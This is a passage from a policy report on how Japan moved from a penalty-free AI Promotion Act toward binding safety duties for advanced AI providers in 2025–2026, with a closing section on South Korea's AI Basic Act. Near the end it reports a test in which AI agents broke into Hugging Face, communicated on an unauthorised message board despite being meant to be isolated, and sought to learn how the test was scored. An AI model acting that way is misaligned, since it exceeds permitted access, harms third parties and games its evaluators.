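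Ikegai's proposal was the most relevant to frontier models. He wanted the government's new guidelines to include a specific code of conduct for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) that met certain conditions. He suggested drawing on the G7's Hiroshima Process and the EU's code of practice. Naganuma, from the electronics company NEC, also wanted guidelines based on international frameworks, but to spare companies duplicate work. Yosuke Okada thought laws and guidelines might come too late and that companies should build their own controls.

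Murakami and Fukuoka both asked for a stronger AISI. Murakami wanted it to become the command centre of Japan's AI safety strategy, while Fukuoka asked for more staff and money and a discussion of certification by outside bodies. The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, said at the same meeting that strengthening AISI was extremely important, especially given how much the public cared about AI's risks. His quick agreement suggests the government was already inclined to strengthen it.

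### The guidelines and Basic Plan of December 2025

The panel's main task that autumn was to advise on two documents the Act calls for, the Article 13 guidelines on responsible development and use and the Basic Plan. Kiuchi had presented the government's view of the risks at a press briefing on 30 July. His slides listed easier and more sophisticated crime, leaks and misuse of personal data, more effective cyberattacks, false information, and effects on jobs, education and copyright. They did not list chemical and biological weapons, which the study group's report had at least mentioned.

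In its first outline of the plan, the government called the moment a chance for a "counteroffensive" (反転攻勢) after Japan's slow start, according to the Digital Agency's *Trends in Generative AI in Japan and Abroad* (2025). The government also promised in the outline to combine innovation with a response to risk. Kiuchi told the panel that Japan first had to get people using AI and could then build innovation on that. He also said the government would revise the plan at least once a year for the time being, which would give anyone who missed the first version another chance within a year.

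The draft plan of December 2025 had four groups of measures: speeding up the use of AI, strengthening its development, leading on governance, and adapting society. The governance measures took up about two pages, roughly as much as each of the first two groups. Ema had asked the government to add "trustworthy" to its slogan about making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, but the slogan still headed the draft's opening chapter without that word.

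The government came to use the phrase "trustworthy AI" often, and by June 2026 it appeared throughout the revised plan. Ema may have contributed to this, but the phrase is common in international AI policy and the LDP was also using it, so its use in the plan is weak evidence of Ema's influence.

The guidelines relied on voluntary effort, which fell short of Ikegai's hopes if he wanted firm commitments from model developers. In its *Submission of Comments* on the draft guidelines (2025), JANE, the business federation that had opposed penalties a year earlier, asked that the passages on privacy, security and "sufficient safety" refer to the latest protective technology. It also asked for tolerance of moderate failures in early research and for lighter requirements on businesses. A research team testing an experimental product might well need that tolerance, but safety researchers have to consider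 that a dangerous ability can first appear at the same early stage.

A subcommittee of the governing LDP had more ambitious plans for AISI. On 19 December it issued an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute, with Britain's as the benchmark. It wanted developers around the world to commission AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release, and wanted AISI to become better at evaluating cyber risks. For the time being, AISI would have to work with other public agencies and private organisations, and build its own technical capacity later.

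Safety researchers often ask for testing before release, and here the request came from the LDP, a governing party. The proposal shows that Murakami and Fukuoka were not the only people who wanted a larger AISI, and that some of the pressure came from people with much more power than a panel member. It does not show whether outside researchers had influenced the LDP.

### The revision of June 2026

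The government revised the plan after only six months. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (Japan Herald, 2026) that the draft revision put new emphasis on cyberattacks carried out with AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The draft also included closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers, and support for technology to detect AI-generated content.

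JANE's comments of 23 June 2026 reproduce many passages of the draft. Three matter most for severe risk:

- **AISI:** It would write guidelines for the safety and security of AI, including systems that act on their own. It would actively evaluate "advanced AI" (高性能AI, a term unrelated to South Korea's legal category of high-performance AI) in order to deter threats to national security. It would also collect and share international information on vulnerabilities and incidents.
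- **The law:** The government would make quicker use of its power to investigate under Article 16. Because advanced AI was making risks more complex and serious, it would also keep reviewing its rules, including the AI Promotion Act itself.
- **Cyber misuse:** Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, twelve ministries and agencies would work on warnings to operators of essential services, early measures in finance, and checks of important government systems with the help of advanced AI. AISI would evaluate how capable AI models were at cyber tasks.

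These passages go well beyond the study group's brief warning about cyberattacks and weapons. By June 2026, the government had a named programme on cyber misuse and a long list of ministries responsible for it. The change on biological weapons and loss of control is less clear. The mention of threats to national security could cover an engineered virus, but cyberattacks are the only misuse the passages describe in any detail. The passages mention systems that act on their own when discussing guidelines for using and developing them safely, and those guidelines may or may not cover an AI that resists being shut down.

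The expert panel discussed the revised draft on 26 June and, according to the minutes, still concentrated on cyber risk. Yosuke Okada said people had known about the cybersecurity problem for a long time, but had to respond in a hurry now that the danger was real. Ito argued that public bodies should give private companies technical guidance on which models they needed for defence, rather than leave them to work it out alone. Yamaguchi wanted the government to treat autonomous manipulation of information as a security risk equal to autonomous cyberattacks. The minutes again record no mention of biological weapons or loss of control. Murakami was not among the twelve members who attended, although AISI's new role was one of the larger changes in the draft.

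Ito and Kitano also discussed a different danger, that another country might cut Japan off from the best models. Ito proposed keeping many models in use so that no supplier would gain much by cutting off access. The draft plan, under the heading of AI sovereignty, also called for Japan to avoid depending on particular countries and companies. "Security" in Japanese AI policy therefore covers both protection from powerful AI and guaranteed access to it. These aims can conflict, because a country that fears losing access has a reason not to impose strict conditions on foreign developers.

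Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's AI Strategy Headquarters settled the draft plan on 10 July. At the meeting, Takaichi named cyberattacks as an example of the new risks. She promised to review the AI Promotion Act and related rules, and to strengthen AISI, so that the government could evaluate advanced AI. Less than two years earlier, the study group had passed over a member's idea of a legal power to demand information from developers.

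Concern about catastrophic risk had grown, at least about cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos is the most convincing explanation. Jiji reported that the government had such models in mind. Even JANE, which usually wanted lighter rules, wrote that because of Mythos and similar models, there was now a realistic threat of AI finding and exploiting unknown software flaws by itself. Safety researchers had long asked governments to test frontier models, but the Japanese text is easier to link to the arrival of Mythos than to any request from a nongovernmental safety expert. However, the LDP had proposed much of AISI's new role before Mythos appeared.

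### Five days to comment

The public could comment on the revised plan from Friday 19 June to Tuesday 23 June 2026, a period with only three working days. The study group's consultation had lasted about four weeks.

JANE complained that the comment period was too short for the government to understand what industry thought, and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint in December, when the public had roughly a week to comment on the draft guidelines. The second time, it acknowledged that the consultation was voluntary. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally requires at least thirty days for comments on draft ordinances, but the government could choose a shorter period for the plan.

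The minutes of 26 June do not explain the five days, but haste is the likely reason. The minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, told the panel that AI and the international situation around it were changing far faster than expected, and that the government hoped to settle the plan in early July. Moving quickly had some value, since a plan that responds to a new cyber threat is less useful if it arrives late. But the passages on AISI and on reviewing the law would affect policy for much longer than one summer, and a few more weeks of discussion would probably have done little harm.

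A short window is hardest on small organisations. JANE has a policy department and, despite its complaint, managed to send 25 numbered comments citing exact pages and lines of the draft. A nonprofit with two employees who study biological risks from AI would have to notice the announcement on Friday, read the draft over the weekend, agree on a position on Monday and submit it on Tuesday. If they wanted advice from a foreign specialist, someone would also have to translate the relevant passages. The nonprofit might manage a paragraph saying that the plan should cover biological weapons, but probably not a detailed proposal for how AISI should test for them. A detailed proposal would be far more useful to an official and much easier to trace in a later text.

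Members of the expert panel had an easier time because they could speak directly to the minister and her officials. Several of them worked for AI companies, so the short window added to the advantage that businesses already had through their seats on the panel.

The government received about 9,000 comments in five days, nearly twice as many as in the earlier consultation. The panel met three days after the deadline, and people at the meeting described the comments differently. Onoda said they were mainly about how to achieve trustworthy AI. Yosuke Okada said most dealt with wording, differences in background understanding and practical points to watch. Ema pointed to worries about human rights and the environment, and urged the government to show that it wanted a dialogue with citizens. Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had sent many of the comments. He said such mass posting defeated the purpose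 of a consultation and might amount to obstruction of official work, and he asked for technical countermeasures.

If Fukuoka was right, the number of submissions is a poor measure of public interest. The volume also made careful arguments harder to find, because officials had three days, from Tuesday to Friday, to go through thousands of submissions before the panel met. Officials could still have read a comment from a safety organisation, but it would have been unlikely to change the plan in that time.

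Ikegai made a more promising suggestion at the June meeting. He said that reviewing the law would be complicated and that the government should create a place where people could concentrate on it with help from academics. Before the meeting ended, Matsuo announced a new working group under the panel to examine the rules for AI. The timing suggests officials had planned the group before Ikegai spoke.

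## Japan's 2026 plan for binding duties on advanced AI

The working group that Matsuo announced in June 2026 first met on 28 October. Its Japanese name, 制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ, roughly means "working group on the legal framework". By the end of November it had the outline of a bill that would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures, report serious harm and obey government orders, with penalties for those who refused. Japan's existing Act, which has no penalties, had then been fully in force for fifteen months.

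The group worked quickly:

- **28 October:** members discussed where the existing law fell short.
- **11 November:** the secretariat presented a first draft of the new duties, and six companies gave their views.
- **18 November:** the secretariat circulated a fuller outline, which members considered without gathering for a meeting.
- **27 November:** the group met to discuss an outline of the bill itself.

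The Cabinet Office omitted the speakers' names from its minutes of the first meeting and did not release all of the companies' papers from the second. The fullest accounts of the released material come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), a news site distinct from the news agency Jiji Press, beginning with *AI Act Review* (2026).

Binding duties were a small part of the government's AI work that autumn, most of which aimed to increase use of the technology. On 22 October a new council under Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara held its first meeting. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's report on the council lists the review of the AI law among five draft topics, alongside the legal monopolies of licensed professions and the status of contracts made by AI agents. The council was also asking companies which regulations hindered them. On 26 October the AI strategy expert panel heard the plan for the working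 group. Officials at that meeting also presented a sketch of Japanese life with AI in 2030 and figures on slow adoption, such as a rate of 8.9 per cent in health care, nursing and welfare, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

### The seven members

Most of the members had advised the government on AI before.

| Member | Post | Earlier part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Joji Shishido (chair) | Law professor, University of Tokyo | Witness before the study group, August 2024 |
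| Naoto Ikegai | Law professor, Hitotsubashi University | Study group; expert panel |
| Jun Okada | Practising lawyer | AI Strategy Council; expert panel |
| Keiji Tonomura | Practising lawyer | Study group |
| Naoaki Okazaki | Computer scientist, Institute of Science Tokyo | No seat on the earlier panels |
| Yosuke Okada | Chief executive of the AI company ABEJA | Expert panel |
| Miho Naganuma | Keidanren; employed by NEC | Study group; expert panel |

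Four of the seven are lawyers, two are from business and one is a computer scientist. None represents consumers, creators or a human rights group, and none comes from an organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk. AISI had no seat here, although its future role was on the agenda. Its head, Akiko Murakami, had sat on both the study group and the expert panel.

In February 2024, well before the AI Promotion Act existed, three of the lawyers (Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai) and their colleagues wrote a draft on legal governance for a project team of the governing LDP. They examined whether frontier models needed a law, and described Europe, the United States and China as moving towards one. The government therefore appointed people who knew the subject and had taken legislation seriously. But they specialize in law and technology and do not fit the definition of nongovernmental safety experts.

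Yosuke Okada's seat is a sign of how far the discussion had moved. He was helping to design special rules for large generative models as ABEJA's chief executive, two years after the company's lawyer told the study group in September 2024 that such rules would hold back innovation.

A different body handled consumer questions. On 29 October, the day after he chaired the working group's first meeting, Shishido spoke to a panel of the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission. He and Kyoko Ishida, a law professor at Waseda University, suggested ways for consumer centres and consumer organisations to use AI, including analysing complaints and alerting the authorities, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. Using a separate panel gave consumer organisations no say in rules about AI accidents, which could harm their members, although it makes sense for misleading chatbots and online shopping.

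### From complaints about Article 16 to a first draft

At the first meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said the government would review AI legislation as a whole. He thought the question was no longer a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the group's founding paper cited growing concern that misuse or unexpected behavior of high-performance AI could put lives in serious danger.

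Much of the discussion concerned Article 16, under which the government investigates AI misuse and gives guidance. One opinion in the minutes was that voluntary information-gathering worked in some places but not in others, and that some disclosure might now have to be compulsory. Another was that the article assumes someone's rights have already been infringed. That makes it unclear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely.

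Members also pointed out a gap in existing law. Laws for particular industries, such as medicine or finance, apply close to the point of use, so they may not apply while a company is developing or experimenting with a model. Other topics included emergency orders when public safety is at stake, immediate punishment without a prior order, and open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) whose makers are unknown.

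Some speakers urged caution. One said that an AI law should not try to address every risk, and another said that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules covered them. The group also heard a warning that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies. The November papers repeated all of these points in some form.

Two weeks later the secretariat presented its draft. It divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of capability, and risks into certain specified risks and all others. The secretariat saw a strong need for binding law only where a highly capable system posed a specified risk. A frontier model that could help plan a biological attack would meet both conditions. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with other cases, such as the same model giving biased career advice or a simple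 program leaking customer data.

The secretariat then separated those who provide AI as a service from those who use it. Criminal law and industry regulation already cover much of what users do, so the draft gave priority to providers. It proposed four elements:

- a duty on providers to take measures against the specified risks
- reports from providers to the government
- a government power to recommend further measures
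- a power to issue orders, with penalties for disobedience.

Kyodo News, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported that the penalties were mainly for companies that refused to cooperate after an attack or after AI ran out of control. The government planned to publish its full reform proposals by the end of the year.

### Six companies and no one else

The working group held its hearing at the same meeting on 11 November. The Cabinet Office asked companies how they saw the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and terrorism, what they did about safety, and what binding or voluntary rules they thought necessary. "Terrorism" here meant attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or explosives (CBRNE).

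Three of the companies were Japanese: the telecommunications group NTT, the AI developer Sakana AI, and SB Intuitions, a language-model developer in the SoftBank group. The other three were Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sakana AI already had a connection to the process through its co-founder Ren Ito, who sits on the expert panel above the working group.

No nonprofit, academic safety group or consumer body gave evidence at the hearing. The 2024 study group had invited mostly companies too, but it also invited professors, a city government and a research network. It would be reasonable to first consult the few companies that must obey the rules, because they know what is technically possible, but they also have the most to gain from a narrow definition of an incident. An independent evaluator could have told the group which of the companies' safety claims outsiders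 can check.

The Cabinet Office published papers from four of the six and marked the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan as not public. Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarised three of the published papers.

Anthropic asked for the most regulation. It said voluntary action was insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. The binding measures it listed included reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted every country to accept the same model evaluation and the same report, and wanted companies' reports under the G7's Hiroshima Process to count towards any legal duty.

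These requests are close to what safety researchers ask for, and they resemble Microsoft's 2024 proposal to the study group. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for making them. A rule for frontier developers would bind its main competitors as well, and mutual recognition of reports would save it considerable work. These reasons don't make the proposal a bad one, but the working group heard the case for binding rules from a company that would be regulated and from nobody independent.

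Google wanted the government to avoid a rigid approach and not to impose duties before a company offers its AI to the public. Google thought any required incident reports should fit in with existing reports on cyber incidents and cover only cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. It also asked that safety standards apply to all businesses, whatever their size or home country, and whether or not they release their models' weights.

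SB Intuitions was worried about trade secrets and asked the government to request only the information it needed. It also argued that if foreign services escaped the rules, companies that took precautions in Japan would carry an unfair share of the cost.

### What the outline would require

According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the outline of 18 November calls regulation of AI development and use as such "not appropriate" and says there is no need to change the national policy of promoting AI to improve competitiveness. It also rejects a general law covering every risk from AI. It reserves binding rules for unknown risks that current law cannot handle, and for areas where harm on an unprecedented scale has become a concrete possibility.

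**Risks.** The outline covers serious social disruption caused by people misusing AI, for example for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, or by AI behaving in unexpected ways. This official proposal for binding law therefore covers both kinds of catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control. The study group's 2025 report mentioned both but proposed no duty for either.

**Companies.** The plan covers providers whose AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and whose service has a certain amount of use in Japan. Specialised services with little potential for harm may be exempt. The usage condition is partly meant to ensure that providers can recognise that they have legal duties in Japan. Foreign companies that meet this condition are also covered.

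The outline urges caution about giving a business that builds another company's model into its own product the same duties as the model's provider. For example, if a travel agency adds a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, the provider is expected to make the model safe.

Providers would have to take measures against the covered risks, but the outline does not specify them. Kyodo gave two examples in a report that IT Home relayed on 29 November. AI would have to refuse questions that could help terrorists, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Providers would have to prevent unexpected behaviour, such as an AI breaking into another company's servers.

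The draft of 11 November had one item on reporting. The outline has two: providers report serious harm that has occurred, and the government can also demand information. The outline calls it essential that officials can gather information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. This addresses the complaint that Article 16 works only after harm has occurred.

**Orders and penalties.** The outline favours what it calls "indirect" penalties, under which a company is punished only for failing to respond to the government, not for neglecting safety itself. According to Kyodo, officials who find a company's measures inadequate first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the company ignores the recommendations, and finally punish the company if it still refuses. AI users are not liable.

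A provider whose model repeatedly gave users workable instructions for growing a dangerous bacterium would pay no penalty, however careless it had been, if it answered officials' questions, accepted their recommendation and fixed the model. South Korea likewise penalizes a company for neglecting risk management only after it has disobeyed an order. Companies therefore have less reason to hide a problem, since admitting it does not expose them to punishment, but the penalty does little to deter a first disaster.

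The outline adds a larger role for AISI, which was not among the four elements a week earlier. It mentions AISI's existing evaluations of model safety but does not define the new tasks.

*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the 27 November outline of the bill kept the duty on providers of advanced AI, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Jiji described it as a duty to prevent cyberattacks and did not mention other weapons. The 18 November outline and Kyodo's account gave a wider list, which suggests that Jiji shortened it and that the group had not dropped biological and other weapons. The government wanted to complete the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

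### How the companies' requests fared

Many clauses in the outline resemble something that a company had requested a week earlier.

| Request on 11 November | Company | Outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for frontier developers, with government oversight | Anthropic | Safety duty for providers of highly capable AI, with orders and penalties |
| Reports of serious incidents | Anthropic | Included |
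| A risk report every six months | Anthropic | Not among the listed duties |
| One evaluation and one report valid everywhere | Anthropic | A general aim of consistency with foreign rules |
| No duties before release | Google | Not settled |
| Reports only on actual serious damage in Japan | Google | Reports when serious harm has occurred, but the government may ask for information earlier |
| No duplication of existing reports | Google | Included |
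| Protection of trade secrets | SB Intuitions | Included, as something to consider when applying the law |
| The same rules for services from abroad | Google, SB Intuitions | Included |

The companies had less influence than the resemblance suggests. The secretariat's draft already contained the safety duty and the orders on the day of the hearing, so Anthropic's evidence cannot have been their source. On 28 October, members of the working group had asked for rules that would also be effective against foreign companies. The draft also included reporting to the government, and a member of the 2024 study group had suggested two years earlier that serious incidents be reported.

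The hearing is more likely to have influenced the clauses on trade secrets and duplicate reports, which are absent from the four-part draft and appear a week after companies asked for them. But companies ask for such things in almost every Japanese consultation, and both committees of the Diet had told the government in 2025 to avoid heavy burdens on business. Naganuma and Yosuke Okada could also have raised these points inside the group. The hearing probably helped get the clauses into the outline, but it was not the only way they could have got there.

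On the substance of safety, the companies had mixed results. The outline's list of duties leaves out the six-monthly risk reports Anthropic proposed, which would have given officials a regular view of what the models could do. Google only partly succeeded in limiting reports to damage that had already happened. Nobody outside the meeting knows what OpenAI and Sakana AI asked for, so their requests can't be traced in the text. This gap matters more for OpenAI, because Jiji named it as one of the bill's apparent targets.

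### What the government has still to decide

The most important gap in the outline is the capability threshold, because it gives no number or test for deciding which models the duties would cover. The secretariat had compared foreign examples for the group. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, while California and other American states set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶, as South Korea does. At the first meeting, a member objected that the computation needed for a given ability will keep falling, and that Japan would also have to measure what models can do.

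With a computation threshold, a company can tell in advance whether the law applies, because it knows roughly how much computation it has used. A capability test follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to design and run it, and a model may become more capable after release, when users give it new tools. If the government chooses a capability test, AISI's unspecified role becomes central to the law. AISI would need access to models, staff able to test them, and some authority when a company disagrees with the result. The items listed in the outline do not settle whether AISI could test a model without the provider's consent.

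The size of the penalties is also uncertain, because the outline gives neither a type nor a maximum. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, for companies that disobey orders, prison terms of up to a year for individuals, and on-site inspections. The Jiji and Kyodo reports contain none of these figures, so the figures need confirmation. If they are right, the maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's, though still small for a company the size of Google. In its comparison, the secretariat put the EU's fines for providers of general-purpose models at up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the American state penalties at up to $1 million.

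Enforcement abroad remains difficult because foreign companies may ignore letters from the Japanese government even if they are subject to Japanese law. South Korea requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but the outline's five items include no such duty.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate because the proposed duties fall on companies that provide a service. Once a capable model's weights are on the internet, a criminal can run it on a rented computer. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions also offers little protection if the user can retrain it. Google asked for equal treatment of open-weight developers, and a member of the group raised the problem of models of unknown origin, but the outline does not resolve either issue.

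It is also unclear whether the duties would apply before a service goes on sale. The secretariat had promised in its draft to work out how to treat research, development and provision, but the duties in the outline concern "AI service providers". A company that already sells AI in Japan might have to control its internal experiments as well, or it might have duties only for the product. Safety researchers would want the first reading, because a dangerous system can cause harm during testing.

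The items listed in the outline would not protect independent researchers who probe commercial models for weaknesses either. NICT, the communications research institute, asked for that protection in the 2025 consultation. Nobody at the November hearing had an obvious interest in repeating the request.

### The risk list in the business guidelines

Under the secretariat's scheme, guidelines would continue to cover three of the four combinations of system and risk. The main guidelines are the AI business guidelines, which are voluntary and issued by the communications and economy ministries. A second expert group was revising their list of AI risks in the same months, and it disclosed less than the expert group on the law.

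Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Working Group Reviewing AI Risks* (2026) describes a nine-member panel led by Hiroshi Nakagawa, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo. Five members work for SoftBank, Rakuten, the insurer Tokio Marine, the health technology company Ubie and the robotics company ugo. The others are a consultant from Deloitte, a lawyer from the Japan Deep Learning Association and the secretary-general of a group concerned with technology for older people. AISI shares the secretariat with the two ministries. Again, no member represents an organisation devoted to catastrophic risk.

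The group is rewriting ten pages of an annex. The current version, from March 2026, has more than twenty headings, from data poisoning and false output to energy use and damage to democracy. In that version, the ministries added risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and from robots. The added risks include unintended actions, mechanisms too complex to control easily, and the writing of malicious code. The communications ministry acknowledged that it had attached the additions to older material without a proper structure.

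The panel met on 31 August, 28 September and 26 October. It moved from a draft list of risks to a method for classifying them and a statement of basic principles. The secretariat withheld its explanatory papers from the public all three times. The minutes record that members held a discussion, but not what anyone said. The communications ministry also withheld its report on the panel's work when a larger committee considered it on 30 October.

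The panel's rules make openness the default, with exceptions for reasons such as protecting someone's interests. The ministries have not published a reason for using an exception. Nihon Jiji Shimbun argued that this reversed the rule, and asked the ministries to release at least the main points of the list and the classification.

Officials may have wanted members to speak freely about unfinished work, and a list of risk categories is far from a finished guideline. But an outside biosecurity researcher cannot propose a better entry on biological misuse without knowing whether the list already has one. If the final list contains the entry she would have suggested, no one can show that she made any difference. The ministries plan to publish the new version in late March 2027, after the committee discusses the wording once or twice more.

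### Why Japan changed course

In early 2025 the study group recommended an Act without penalties. Several events between then and November 2026 could explain different parts of the change.

Claude Mythos is the best explanation for the decision to reconsider the law. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to the model because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Jiji Press reported that the Japanese government had such models in mind when it promised in June's draft Basic Plan to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act. The government did not yet propose penalties.

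In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published its investigation as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

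The break-in happened too late to explain the June draft, but it probably explains the attention paid in November to unexpected behaviour. Kyodo's example of an AI breaking into another company's servers closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. Kyodo does not name the incident, and the worry about uncontrolled AI is much older. Still, a server break-in is an unusual example of that worry, and OpenAI was among the companies that the working group invited. The duty might not have covered the incident itself, because the agents were taking part in a test and the outline concerns services.

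Jiji cited rising cyberattacks as background to the bill. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI. The surge came too late to have started the review, but it made delay harder to defend. It does little to explain the clauses on biological and nuclear terrorism.

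Foreign laws gave the working group a model and a justification, and the outline cites the duties that California and the EU impose on AI companies. The EU's AI Act was already in force when the study group rejected a similar approach, so that law alone was not enough to persuade Japan. The later American state laws made binding duties less risky for Japanese policymakers. A member of the study group had warned against rules stricter than America's, and by 2026 the largest developers already faced binding rules at home.

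The refusals under Article 16 are the most convincing reason for the penalties. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the outline reports that some businesses had not cooperated with government investigations. The penalties address this problem, as they punish failure to answer or obey the government but not unsafe development itself. The refusals also support the account of the study group member who had found foreign companies uninterested in guidelines without penalties, and they gave the government a reason to act on the Diet committees' request for effective measures against uncooperative companies.

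The outline does not name the companies or the investigations, so the refusals may have involved deepfakes or personal data, with no connection to catastrophic harm. Officials wanted stronger powers over AI companies because of these refusals, and over frontier models in particular because of the security events of 2026.

In the same year, the government was moving towards binding law on severe risks, which had drawn 55 comments in 2025, but it chose voluntary principles for copyright. On 18 August officials presented basic principles for generative AI companies to an expert panel, which approved them. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that the principles were meant to make companies more open amid worries about copyright, but had no legal force or penalties. Creators and publishers had organisations to speak for them and had sent far more comments on AI policy than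 anyone concerned with biological weapons.

Public pressure therefore explains little of the turn to binding duties. Evidence from nongovernmental safety experts also explains little, since the working group invited no such experts. Among the outside advisers, Ikegai has the strongest claim to some credit. In September 2025 he requested a code of conduct for foundation model developers that would apply only to models meeting certain conditions. The outline is also limited to models that meet certain conditions, but it uses legal duties instead of a code of conduct. Before the outline, his proposals, starting with the LDP draft of 2024, had produced no binding rule. The government acted after Mythos, the break-in and the refusals, when he and two of his co-authors from 2024 had seats on the working group.

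## How South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act

South Korea wrote a safety duty for the largest AI models into law almost two years before Japan's working group proposed one. The National Assembly passed it with little reported debate, as part of a bill that both main parties supported mainly as industrial policy. Rights groups had campaigned over the legislation since early 2023 and won several changes. The journalists, lawyers and campaigners who have described the process do not mention any organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

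### "Permit first, regulate later"

South Korea's national AI strategy of December 2019 already followed the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later, according to APC. Companies could bring new products to market without prior restrictions, and the state would make rules once problems appeared. Until then, the government relied mainly on ethical codes that companies applied to themselves.

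The chatbot Lee Luda, launched in December 2020, made hateful remarks about women, disabled people and other groups. Its developer had trained it on private KakaoTalk messages without the users' consent (Lee, 2025, *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*). In May 2021, 120 civil society organisations called for a different kind of AI law from the one the Assembly was preparing. They wanted a national supervisor, risk assessments, transparency and a way for injured people to obtain redress.

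On 14 February 2023, a subcommittee of the Assembly's science committee approved a bill that merged several members' proposals and included the principle of "permit first, regulate later". The fullest history of what followed is *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Several of its authors work for groups that fought the bill, so its dates and documents are more useful than its judgments. The report says that the subcommittee's minutes show no substantial debate on the main issues, and that the bill gave companies no responsibilities for controlling AI's risks.

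Civil society groups asked the full committee not to take up the bill. MSIT answered their objections in writing on 26 April 2023, and the groups sent a rebuttal. On 21 August, the National Human Rights Commission recommended to the Assembly's speaker that the principle be removed and that the bill include safeguards against discrimination and human rights violations, including human rights impact assessments.

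MSIT gave up the principle but added none of the stronger duties on companies. It said publicly that it had revised the bill to reflect civil society's views. According to Chang and colleagues, it told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" those views.

This is a good case of influence because the groups' request is on record, the matching change followed, and the ministry gave the request as its reason. The Commission's recommendation probably helped, although the groups had objected first. But they were rights groups, and the change removed a sentence and put little in its place. A company that neglected the risks of its AI would have had nearly the same legal position with or without the principle.

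The ministry then tried to get the revised bill passed before the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. In April it convened a panel of twenty experts from universities, law firms and industry. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that participants at the first meeting urged the Assembly to pass the bill within the session to end uncertainty for companies and investors. The ministry also cited the AI summit that Seoul was about to host as a reason to pass it. The bill expired when the Assembly's term ended.

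### New bills and a public hearing

Members of the next Assembly began introducing new bills almost immediately. Jeong Jeom-sik of the ruling People Power Party introduced one signed by all the party's members, which campaigners regarded as the government's own. It left out the old principle, as MSIT had promised. Two other bills, one from each side of the chamber, restored the principle, but the final Act did not include it.

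The Assembly merged nineteen bills by the count of the law firm Shin & Kim: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two sponsored jointly. FPF counts twenty. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), the ruling party's bills emphasised industrial development and the opposition's emphasised trustworthiness, ethics and management systems.

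The science committee held its public hearing on 24 September 2024. Asia Economy's *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox* reports the evidence of four witnesses:

- **Choi Kyung-jin**, a law professor at Gachon University and president of the Korean Association for AI and Law, asked for special exceptions to help developers. He wanted them to be able to use personal data in a secure setting and to train on copyrighted works without prior consent, with modest compensation afterwards. He also proposed a new licence for public data.
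- **Bae Kyung-hoon**, head of LG AI Research, said companies already had strong reasons to behave well because customers' trust decided whether they survived. He wanted regulation to address misuse rather than the technology itself.
- **Ko Hwan-kyoung**, a lawyer, wanted definitions compatible with foreign laws and narrow enough to avoid regulating too much. He also belonged to the ministry's expert panel.
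- **Yoo Seung-ik**, a research professor at Handong University, said the bills contained too little regulation. He asked who exactly had to comply, what their obligations were, and where affected people could complain. He was also a deputy director of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD).

Of the four witnesses, one was sympathetic to rights groups and none to catastrophic-risk researchers. Bae came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when he mentioned that LG used a red team to find weaknesses in its models, but he cited this as evidence that voluntary efforts were working.

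### From party deal to final vote

APC places the Act's passage in the political crisis of December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The last votes did take place then, but the parties had settled the matter earlier:

- **13 November:** the policy chiefs of the two main parties agreed on the AI Basic Act.
- **21 November:** the bill review subcommittee approved the merged text.
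- **26 November:** the science committee approved it unanimously, according to the law firm Yulchon.
- **3 December:** Yoon declared martial law, and withdrew it within hours.
- **14 December:** the Assembly impeached him.
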